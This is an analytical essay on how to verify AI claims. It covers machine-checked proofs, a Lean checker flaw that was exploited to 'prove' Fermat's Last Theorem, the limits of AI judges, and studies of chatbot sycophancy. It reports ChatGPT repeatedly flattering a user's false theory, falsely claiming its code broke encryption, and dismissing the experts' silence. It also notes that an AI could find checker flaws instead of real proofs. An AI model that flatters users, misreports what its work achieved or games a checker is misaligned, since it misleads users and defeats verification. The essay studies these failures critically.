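A chatbot's track record on one kind of work may not carry over to others, and it can overstate the chatbot's ability if the test pieces are famous. A model may reject a well-known failed theory because the refutation was in its training data, which doesn't show that it could find the flaw in a new theory. Gorbett and colleagues measured how well one kind of record carries over. They trained a program on known answers to pick out the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. On a scale where 0.5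 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on new claims from the same collection and about 0.65 on claims from collections it hadn't seen. A user who tests a chatbot on planted errors in school essays and then asks it about a theory of consciousness should expect that kind of drop, but can't measure it without an answer key for the theory.

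## What counts as verification, and where AI judgement has earned trust

An answer key is useful because nothing the chatbot says can change it. More generally, verification is a test that would have failed if the claim had been false, and whose result doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. Asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real met neither condition. Looking up the docket number met both, because an invented case can't be in the court's records and nothing ChatGPT says can change those records.

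"Would have failed" usually means that false claims seldom, rather than never, pass the test, so a pass has a high likelihood ratio. If a test passes 90% of true claims and 0.1% of false ones, the ratio is 900, and a pass raises a 2% chance that a claim is true to about 95%. Approval from the selective judge in the earlier examples raised the same 2% chance to 11%.

People often call things "verified" that don't meet this definition. In a review, a person or a model reads the work and gives an opinion. That can be very valuable, but it is only as reliable as the reviewer's record, unless it points to a fault the user can confirm. Agreement between reviewers adds opinions, and plausibility only measures how well a claim fits the reader's expectations. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs, told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to bridge gaps in a proof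 with plausible-sounding filler. A reader who checks only for plausibility will miss those gaps.

### A counterexample anyone can compute

The simplest kind of verification is a calculation that anyone can repeat. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the map.

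The mathematician Terence Tao gives the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Writing u for 1 + xy, it is:

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), as a glance at the formula confirms. So does (1, −3/2, 13/2). There xy is −3/2, so u and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the three parts of the answer are:

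- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two different inputs give the same output, so no map can undo F. The remaining step, showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere, takes more algebra but no judgement. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes short code that does the calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the example in Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying proofs.

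The counterexample was much harder to find than to check. Tao calculates that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to vanish, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. But a person can check the result without knowing how the model found it or whether the model is reliable.

Verifying a counterexample doesn't require the model's opinion. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before a counterexample was found a couple of days earlier. Claude's training data probably ended before the discovery, and it replied that no one had found a counterexample and the problem was still open. A user who trusted that answer would have rejected a correct result.

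The calculation settles only the claim it tests. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, and the arithmetic doesn't show why the example works. Tao later worked out much of the reason, but still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

### Proofs a machine can check

Most theorems can't be settled by a short calculation. Showing that an algorithm is fast on every possible input, for example, takes a proof, and experts can miss an error in a long proof for years. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a step doesn't follow, the check fails, however convincing the step looks.

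OpenAI used Lean in October 2026 when its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis said that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. With m conditions, the new algorithm takes time

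(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n ÷ √log n)

where O stands for a fixed constant at most. As n grows, log log n ÷ √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c.

Fortnow hadn't checked the proof himself but considered it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. Besides the Lean proof, which establishes a slightly weaker bound, Anthropic had already released a separate paper, and two researchers had posted simpler proofs.

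Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one people have in mind. Suppose someone formalises a theorem about all whole numbers n above 2 and accidentally adds the condition that n is below 2. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem makes no claim about any number, and Lean will accept a trivial proof of it. A person has to read the statement and its definitions to catch this. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, did so for the refutation and found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result with the weaker bound.

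Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. No computer could store an input large enough for the new method to help. The proof is right, but it doesn't mean that computers can now solve 3-SAT quickly. Fortnow adds that many other problems were known to be hard only if the hypothesis held. Those problems may still be hard, but the hypothesis can no longer be used as evidence that they are.

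Mismatches between a formal statement and its intended meaning seem to be common in ordinary formal work. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of programming tasks with specifications written in Lean, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. CLEVER's creators had accepted all 80 as errors. A program proved correct against such a specification could do the wrong thing. Reading a specification is still far easier than reading the proof, so a formal proof leaves people less to check, but they have to check it carefully.

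Mathematicians have begun to require a machine check before announcing a result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine reported that the machine check, done in Lean, gave mathematicians confidence in the answer. According to Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, published three results that Lean had verified and held back a fourth because its check hadn't finished.

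### Tests and proofs for software

People usually check a program by running it and comparing its output with the right answer. This meets the definition because the result doesn't depend on what the model says about its code. But passing shows only that the program works on the inputs tested. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, a hundred random tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and it takes 3,000 tests to bring that down to 5%. Tests are also weaker evidence when the programmer, human or AI, can see them, because the programmer can write the expected answers into the program.

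A proof can cover inputs that no one has tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) reports that the proofs ran to 180 million lines. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

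EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a theorem that, for 239 test programs, any input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. That covers far more inputs than any computer could test. The proof assumes that the processor and operating system behave like its mathematical model of them. It doesn't establish that the libraries give the right answers, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could still have a valid proof that it never crashes.

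Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with this, so they have an interest in saying so. But Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about the technology, writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that hearing a system has been formally verified doesn't give him much confidence that it is correct. Both warnings are about what a proof covers, so neither is a reason to doubt that the 239 programs have the property Claude proved.

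### Sources and experiments

Checking a citation means opening the source and reading it. Confirming that a link works shows only that there is a page at that address. A real docket number doesn't prove that a case exists, since the one ChatGPT gave for *Varghese* belonged to another case. Even a real case may not say what the brief claims, or may have been overruled. For a factual claim, the source also needs some basis of its own, so a chatbot's answer that somebody posted online isn't independent confirmation.

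A theory about the world needs an experiment, and registering the prediction publicly first, as eggsyntax advises, makes that experiment a real test. Otherwise, a researcher can keep changing the analysis until the result is statistically significant, as Baumann and colleagues did for nearly every hypothesis with no real effect. When the prediction is registered first, a false prediction passes the usual statistical threshold about 5% of the time. If the experiment is large enough to detect a true effect 80% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16.

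If an amateur theory has a 2% chance of being sound, passing one experimental test raises that chance to about 25%, and passing an independent repeat raises it to about 84%. So a single successful experiment is far better evidence than a chatbot's praise, but it isn't enough to establish an unlikely theory. These figures also assume that the prediction would probably fail if the theory were wrong. A new theory of gravity that predicts that dropped apples fall will pass every time, but so will the existing theory, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result doesn't favour the new theory.

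### Why the model's confidence doesn't matter

Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's attempted proofs is right. If a proof checker accepts every right proof and one in every million wrong ones, 99.9% of the proofs it accepts will be right. If an AI judge approves 80% of right proofs and 30% of wrong ones, about 0.3% of the proofs it approves will be right. With a good enough checker, even a very unreliable model can supply trustworthy results, and the user never has to ask how sure the model is.

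A model's opinion of its own mathematics can be too confident or too doubtful. ChatGPT Sol Ultra predicted that it would settle about 54 open conjectures, but it settled nine. Claude was too doubtful about a result on the Riemann zeta function, an important object in number theory. Anthropic reports that Claude at first expressed scepticism about its own finding and reached the result after some encouraging prompts. Encouragement would have made Claude's own verdict unreliable, but it did no harm here because Claude also produced a formal version of the proof, which a computer can check.

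The one-in-a-million figure holds only if wrong proofs pass the checker by accident. An AI system that tries thousands of times to get a pass might find a flaw in the checker instead of a proof. Real checkers have flaws, and the security company Trail of Bits describes one in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Its researchers came across the flaw while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6.

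The flaw was in how Lean cuts pieces out of text. Given a request for a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, but its compiled code returned the whole text. The researchers could use a command that lets a proof rely on compiled code to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so they used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed its usual check marks.

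Days earlier, Claude had completed a genuine Lean proof of the same theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that it is 13 million lines long, which is too long for anyone to read through. People can still tell the two proofs apart, because Lean can list the assumptions a proof rests on. The list for the bogus proof included an extra assumption that the compiled code was right. The kernel had no fault, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

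Trail of Bits recommends following Lean's guidance for checking proofs externally, and calls for more work on alternative kernels. A separately written checker is less likely to have the same bug as the first, and a second chatbot often lacks that independence. Both Lean and Isabelle accepted the Jacobian counterexample, so it already has this protection.

### A judgement with no external check

These successes don't show that a model can tell good ideas from bad ones when there is no calculation to run. Researchers face that problem whenever they choose what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can help, using the question of which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. No proof could settle that, and carrying out both projects would take months and might still leave people disagreeing.

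The researchers started with 93 proposals by people in a research programme at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have led to them, added some questions of their own, and kept 45 questions. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in all. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set alone, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

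The experts often disagreed. Before any discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, the match was 68% for preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and the model had to pick the proposal that the researcher had preferred.

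| Judge | Agreement with the preferred choice |
|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best model | 60% |
| Guessing | 50% |
| The lowest-scoring model | about 41% |

For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals. To get the human figure, Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score for each proposal at random from the researchers who hadn't taken part in the confident researcher's discussion, and checked which proposal had the higher score. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The human scores had also benefited from discussion, while the models judged alone.

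If the two proposals are equally likely to be the preferred one, a choice by Fable 5 has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5, and a choice by the researchers has a ratio of about 3.3. But with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 is only just distinguishable from chance. It was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had been guessing independently, the best would have scored at least 60% about two times in five. However, with more time to reason, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. Fable 5 probably has some ability to pick the preferred proposal, but 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals are too few to establish how much.

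The full paper, also called *TASTE*, reports that swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Their prompt included the human scorers' guide, with its instruction not to focus on this, but the question still appeared to drive their choice in 42% of cases where both proposals came from the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 right.

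A prompt can affect judgement even on a task like this, and removing a distraction helped more than telling the models to ignore it. Most models did worse without the scorers' guide. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to guess which techniques particular researchers liked, which might raise their scores without making them better at judging research.

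Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the leading models on general tests of how well AI carries out tasks as an agent, yet both scored near chance on *TASTE*. A model that guesses will often score a little under 50% on 92 pairs, so such a score doesn't prove that a model's taste is the reverse of the researchers'. But these scores give little sign that the rapid progress in mathematics has carried over to this kind of judgement.

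The models may also sometimes be right and the researchers wrong. *TASTE* judges models against the researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful results. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. This makes the test good evidence that current models can't stand in for these researchers, but weaker evidence about who can recognise good research.

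### Marking the judge against people

Much everyday use of AI judges falls between checking a Lean proof and assessing a research proposal. There is no mechanical test for whether feedback on a student's program is helpful or a reply is sycophantic, but people can label a sample, and researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with the labels. AI judgement itself can earn trust this way. In *FIGS*, for example, the AI judge agreed with human labels on sycophancy about as well as people agreed with each other. That supports using the judge to compare rates of sycophancy over hundreds of conversations, but not relying on any single verdict, since people disagreed with each other fairly often too.

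Errors in the labels limit what the comparison can show. Suppose one proposal in each *TASTE* pair really is better, and the researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors. Agreement of 77% would then mean that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would score only about 87% against their labels, and a model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. A prejudice shared by the researchers is a worse problem, because a judge with the same prejudice would score higher and nothing in the data would reveal it.

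Good labels are expensive, so developers would like to collect a few and let an AI judge do the rest. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved a limit on how much this can save. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a new model's answers are right. The judge marks a very large number of answers, people mark a small random sample of them, and the developer uses the sample to correct the judge's bias. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, the correction reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a factor of at most

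1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The theorem is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, the developer still needs at least half as many human labels as they would without the judge, however good the correction is.

The reason is fairly simple when every mark is either "right" or "wrong". A judge that approved everything would be correct exactly as often as the model is. Each wrong answer it rejects improves on that, and each right answer it rejects makes it worse. So if the judge is no more accurate than the model, at least half of its rejections must be mistaken. That keeps ρ² at or below one half. (A judge so bad that its approval counts against an answer is a separate case, because the developer could reverse its marks.)

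The table shows the effect for a model that is right 90% of the time, if the developer would need 1,000 human labels without a judge.

| The judge | Its marks are correct | ρ² | Human labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly approves as often as it wrongly rejects | 90% | 0.20 | about 800 |
| Never approves a wrong answer | 90% | 0.44 | about 560 |
| Wrongly approves as often as it wrongly rejects | 98% | 0.79 | about 210 |

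The judge in the top row is right 90% of the time, but it approves half of the model's wrong answers and reduces the number of labels needed by only a fifth. In the experiments by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, the reductions were smaller than the theoretical limit.

The theorem assumes that the human labels are correct and come from a random sample of the same questions. It also assumes unlimited verdicts from the judge, which favours the judge. It concerns estimates of a model's overall accuracy, so a particular criticism from a weaker judge may still be correct and useful. The theorem doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the model, as in the bottom row. That can happen when a strong model marks a weaker one, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

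The limit applies most often to the newest models, because there may be no better model to judge them. If a company would need 1,000 expert labels to measure its best model, and its only judge is no more accurate than that model, the company still has to pay experts for at least 500 labels.

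## Why people take praise for a check

Most people who ask a chatbot for an opinion have no answer key or proof checker, so its reply may be the only check they get. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, relied on such replies for three weeks in May 2025. The New York Times analysed his chat history for a story that DT Next also ran, as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

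Brooks began by asking ChatGPT to explain pi. He added some loose thoughts about numbers and time, and ChatGPT called one of them "revolutionary". Brooks hadn't finished high school and was sceptical, so about eight hours after his first question he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

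Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote programs to attack the kind of encryption that protects online payments, and it reported success even though they made little progress. Trying to break encryption is a good external check because the attempt clearly succeeds or fails. But Brooks heard the result only from ChatGPT, and he lacked the expertise to see that it was false.

He wrote to security experts and government agencies at ChatGPT's urging. Only one person replied, a mathematician who asked for proof. ChatGPT explained the silence from everyone else as a sign of how serious his findings were, when it was a reason to doubt them.

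The silence still bothered him. He asked ChatGPT whether the whole thing could have been a hallucination, and it answered, "The work is sound." He then described the project to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)", and that reply ended his belief in the discovery. After a long argument, ChatGPT said the discovery wasn't real.

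Gemini gave Brooks a second opinion based on a description, which is much weaker than verification. Its reply mentioned that language models can generate convincing false narratives, so Brooks had probably told it that a chatbot was involved. The Times later gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of the ChatGPT conversation and asked each for the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Starting a new conversation therefore seems to have mattered more than switching to another company's chatbot. ChatGPT's late admission deserves no more weight than its reassurances, because by then Brooks was pressing it for the opposite answer.

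### A reader who recognised the warning signs

A commenter on eggsyntax's post about false breakthroughs wrote that they had been using a chatbot to help build a theory combining several fields when they found the post. Its warning signs matched their project so closely that they felt "crushed and humiliated". But they reasoned that the chatbot had only helped organise their own ideas, half-convinced themselves that the post didn't apply to them, and kept working with a sense of dread.

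The experts they wrote to never replied, and they didn't want to post the theory publicly in case it was good. They decided to write it up for peer review, which they saw as the only way to free themselves, because reviewers would have to make an honest attempt to evaluate it. They also warned that posts like eggsyntax's could discourage people with sensible ideas, and their own idea may have been sensible.

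Brooks and the commenter had both tried and failed to find a human judge. Experts have little reason to answer a stranger's email about a new theory, while a chatbot answers at any hour. This helps explain why people ask chatbots for verdicts, but not why they believe the answers.

### Reasons that sound right

ChatGPT gave Brooks explanations along with the praise. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge an answer from its explanation. Participants saw a question and a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

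The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, and on the multiple-choice questions they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The internal confidence contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

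Longer explanations made people more confident in the chatbot's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text seems to have made people more willing to believe an answer, whether or not it was right.

People did respond sensibly to "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Most participants knew too little about the multiple-choice subjects to check the answers, though such people are also the most likely to depend on the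 explanation.

People who know the subject may gain little from an explanation either. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, showed a model's answers to competition mathematics problems to 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the model's working and 80.9% with it. The difference, about four judgements in 152, is too small to show that the working did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

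Zhu and colleagues then used AI judges in place of people, after finding moderate agreement between the two. They scored models on how well their explanations helped a judge accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The most accurate models tended to get the lowest scores, mainly because judges missed more of their errors. For one small model, they looked at wrong answers that judges had accepted without an explanation. When judges saw the explanation too, they caught 72% of these before the model was trained on preferences and 60% after. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the explanations for wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues to the errors.

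Changing the style of the explanations didn't help the AI judges, and neither did adding statements of confidence that matched the model's accuracy. The second result seems to conflict with what Steyvers and colleagues found in people, possibly because the judges and questions were different. New information, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts or an outside fact-check, did help.

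### The look of a referee's report

The mathematician Terence Tao examined some of Brooks's formulas for the Times. He said that chatbots' long, polished replies add to the problem, because their numbered lists look structured and rigorous.

When a human referee writes three detailed pages about a paper, the length is some evidence that they read it closely, since faking such a report takes effort and could embarrass them. A chatbot can produce three pages on any paper in seconds, and they would look about the same whether or not it found anything out, so their length and layout are almost no evidence of a close reading. A reader used to human reports may still treat them as evidence.

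There is less evidence for layout as a separate cause than for length. Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were, but not whether they looked like reports. Zhu and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which an answer's format alone affected how often errors were detected.

### Skill on other questions

Brooks had used ChatGPT for years before he asked it about pi. It had suggested recipes for his sons and told him that his dog would probably survive eating a shepherd's pie. His trust in it had grown over those years. "I always felt like it was right," he told the Times.

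MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on people's habit of inferring one skill from another. If a friend is fussy about grammar, people expect the friend to be good at constructing sentences too, even if they have never asked. People judge language models the same way. The habit works reasonably well with other people, whose related skills tend to go together, but a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems similar.

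AI's recent successes in mathematics make it more tempting to take a chatbot's praise for a check. But several leading models scored near chance on *TASTE*, the test with research proposals, which suggests that those successes are little reason to trust a chatbot's opinion of a vague new theory.

### What flattery does to conviction and trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models take the user's side and how this affects people. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on requests for personal advice, forum posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and statements about harmful acts.

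According to the paper's summary figure, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did, which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. For general advice, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models "48%" more. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39%, which suggests that the models affirmed users about 87% of the time, rather than the 58% that a relative increase would give. The differences for the three sets were 48, 51 and 47, which average about 49. The researchers chose forum posts where the forum had blamed the writer, so the human rate for that set was 0%, and the average depends partly on that choice.

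They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the differences between people who got flattering replies and those who got critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

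| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

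These differences don't show how much flattery alone raised people's conviction, because there was no neutral reply to compare with. Some of the gap may come from criticism making the other group less sure. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

A warm tone didn't clearly change how people judged the dispute, so a user who asks for a cold style may be swayed just as easily. Participants often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that labelled the source, flattery had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

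### Praise after a request for harshness

Asking a chatbot for brutal honesty makes its praise stronger evidence only if the request changes which work it approves. Praise after such a request makes the work seem to have passed a strict test, but the user can't tell from one reply whether the request changed what the chatbot approves or only its tone.

A chatbot's approval can be more convincing when it follows criticism, because the chatbot appears willing to find fault. This may have happened to the person who asked for cold criticism of some domain names and got harsh criticism that ended in approval. Brooks also invited disagreement when he asked for reality checks, and he may have trusted the reassurances more because of that.

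Cheng and colleagues' finding about perceived objectivity fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly. People who already agreed with the adviser may have been more inclined to call it objective. A better experiment would have half the participants request harshness, show everyone the same praise, and compare how much the two groups trusted it. None of the studies here did that, so this cause has less support than fluent explanations do.

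### Fifty reassurances in one conversation

Suppose Brooks's theory started with a 2% chance of being sound, and each reassurance had the flattering chatbot's likelihood ratio of 1.19. Fifty independent reassurances would multiply the odds by about 5,400 and raise the chance to 99%. If the first reply determined all the later ones, the 50 together would have a ratio of only 1.19, and the chance would rise to 2.4%.

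Real reassurances fall between these extremes, but in one long conversation they are probably much closer to the second. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, compares chatbots to improvising actors who keep adding to a scene. Once the story was about an earth-shattering new kind of mathematics, a suggestion to get some sleep would have spoiled it. She also points out that ChatGPT's memory feature can carry the story into new chats.

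Asking a chatbot 50 times feels like diligence, and it would be if the replies came from 50 independent experts. If Brooks reasoned this way, his mistake was to treat the chatbot's replies as independent. He could then have combined them perfectly and still become almost certain of a false theory.

### Whether a perfect reasoner would escape

Irrationality or illness might explain such beliefs, but clinicians disagreed about Brooks. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist he saw afterwards did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Two papers from 2026 avoid this dispute by examining what would happen to a user who reasons flawlessly.

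Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who tells a chatbot a hypothesis and gets an example in return. An impartial chatbot takes its examples from the world. A sycophantic one picks examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were true, and the user, not knowing this, updates by Bayes' rule as if they came from the world. If h is any hypothesis, h\* the one the user states and d the example, then:

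average belief in h afterwards = Σ p(h | d) × p(d | h\*) × p(h\*) = p(h)

The sum covers every hypothesis the user might state and every example the chatbot might give. Yudkowsky's rule requires people to expect no change in their belief on average. But if the chatbot is impartial, the user's belief does move towards the truth on average, because the examples depend on what is true. A sycophantic chatbot's examples depend only on what the user already believed, so the user's average belief doesn't change, whatever the truth is.

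For example, suppose many users give a false rule a 70% chance and the true rule 30%. A certain result appears 80% of the time under the false rule and 20% under the true one. After one example from an impartial chatbot, average belief in the false rule falls to about 48%. After one example from the sycophantic chatbot, it stays at 70%. But a user who states the false rule five times and gets the result four times, as that rule predicts, becomes more than 99% sure that the false rule is right.

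Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the rule. If someone guessed "goes up by two", the sequence 8, 10, 12 would support the guess, while 2, 8, 14 would refute it.

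| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To support the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot affected people much as the deliberately supportive one did. People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often and became much less confident, appropriately, since most of their guesses were wrong. The chatbot may have taken a guess as a request for matching examples rather than trying to flatter anyone. The task was also short and had nothing at stake. But the result shows that true examples can mislead people if the chatbot chooses them to fit the guess.

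In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations. The user starts undecided about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe, and in each of 100 rounds voices an opinion based on their current belief. The chatbot privately sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. It either reports one at random or gives the reply that best supports the user's opinion, whether or not that reply is true. The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false view.

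With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became certain of the falsehood. This became more common as flattery increased, with a clear rise even when the chatbot flattered in 10% of rounds. When every reply was flattery, half of the users ended up certain of the falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

A chatbot that reports only true facts can still mislead, as a simplified case shows. Suppose vaccines are safe, but the user says in every round that they are dangerous. The chatbot has two facts to choose from each round and always reports one that suggests danger if it has one. At least one of the two will suggest danger 64% of the time, so in 100 typical rounds the user hears 64 facts suggesting danger and 36 suggesting safety. A user who thinks the chatbot picks facts at random will multiply the odds by 1.5 in the direction each fact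 points. Starting from even odds, the 28 extra facts suggesting danger bring the user to odds of about 85,000 to 1 that vaccines are dangerous.

A user who knew the chatbot's rule would reach the opposite conclusion from the same 100 replies. The chatbot would have a fact suggesting danger 84% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 64% of the time if they were safe, so hearing one favours danger by a factor of only 0.84 ÷ 0.64 = 1.31. A fact suggesting safety appears only when the chatbot has no other kind to give, and it favours safety by a factor of 2.25. Together the replies favour safety by about 130,000 to 1. The naive user's only mistake was a false belief about how the chatbot chose its facts.

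The models show that careful reasoning doesn't protect someone who is wrong about how reliable their source is. That doesn't make Brooks's belief reasonable, because the models assume that the user trusts the chatbot, and a sensible person might have stopped trusting it when the experts stayed silent.

### Whether knowing about flattery is enough

The simplified case also supports the more hopeful view that people who know about flattery can discount it. Chandra and colleagues tested this in their simulation with a user who knew how the chatbot flatters but not how often. The user had to work that out from the replies while also judging the claim.

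Such users became certain of the falsehood far less often. When an ideal user with a correct picture of the chatbot is at least 99% sure of a claim, it is true at least 99% of the time. So if the claim is true in half of all conversations, that user can become that sure in at most 1 in 99 of the conversations where it is false. This limit is an average over all the levels of flattery the user considered possible. The naive user who heard nothing but flattery became that sure of the falsehood in one of every two such conversations.

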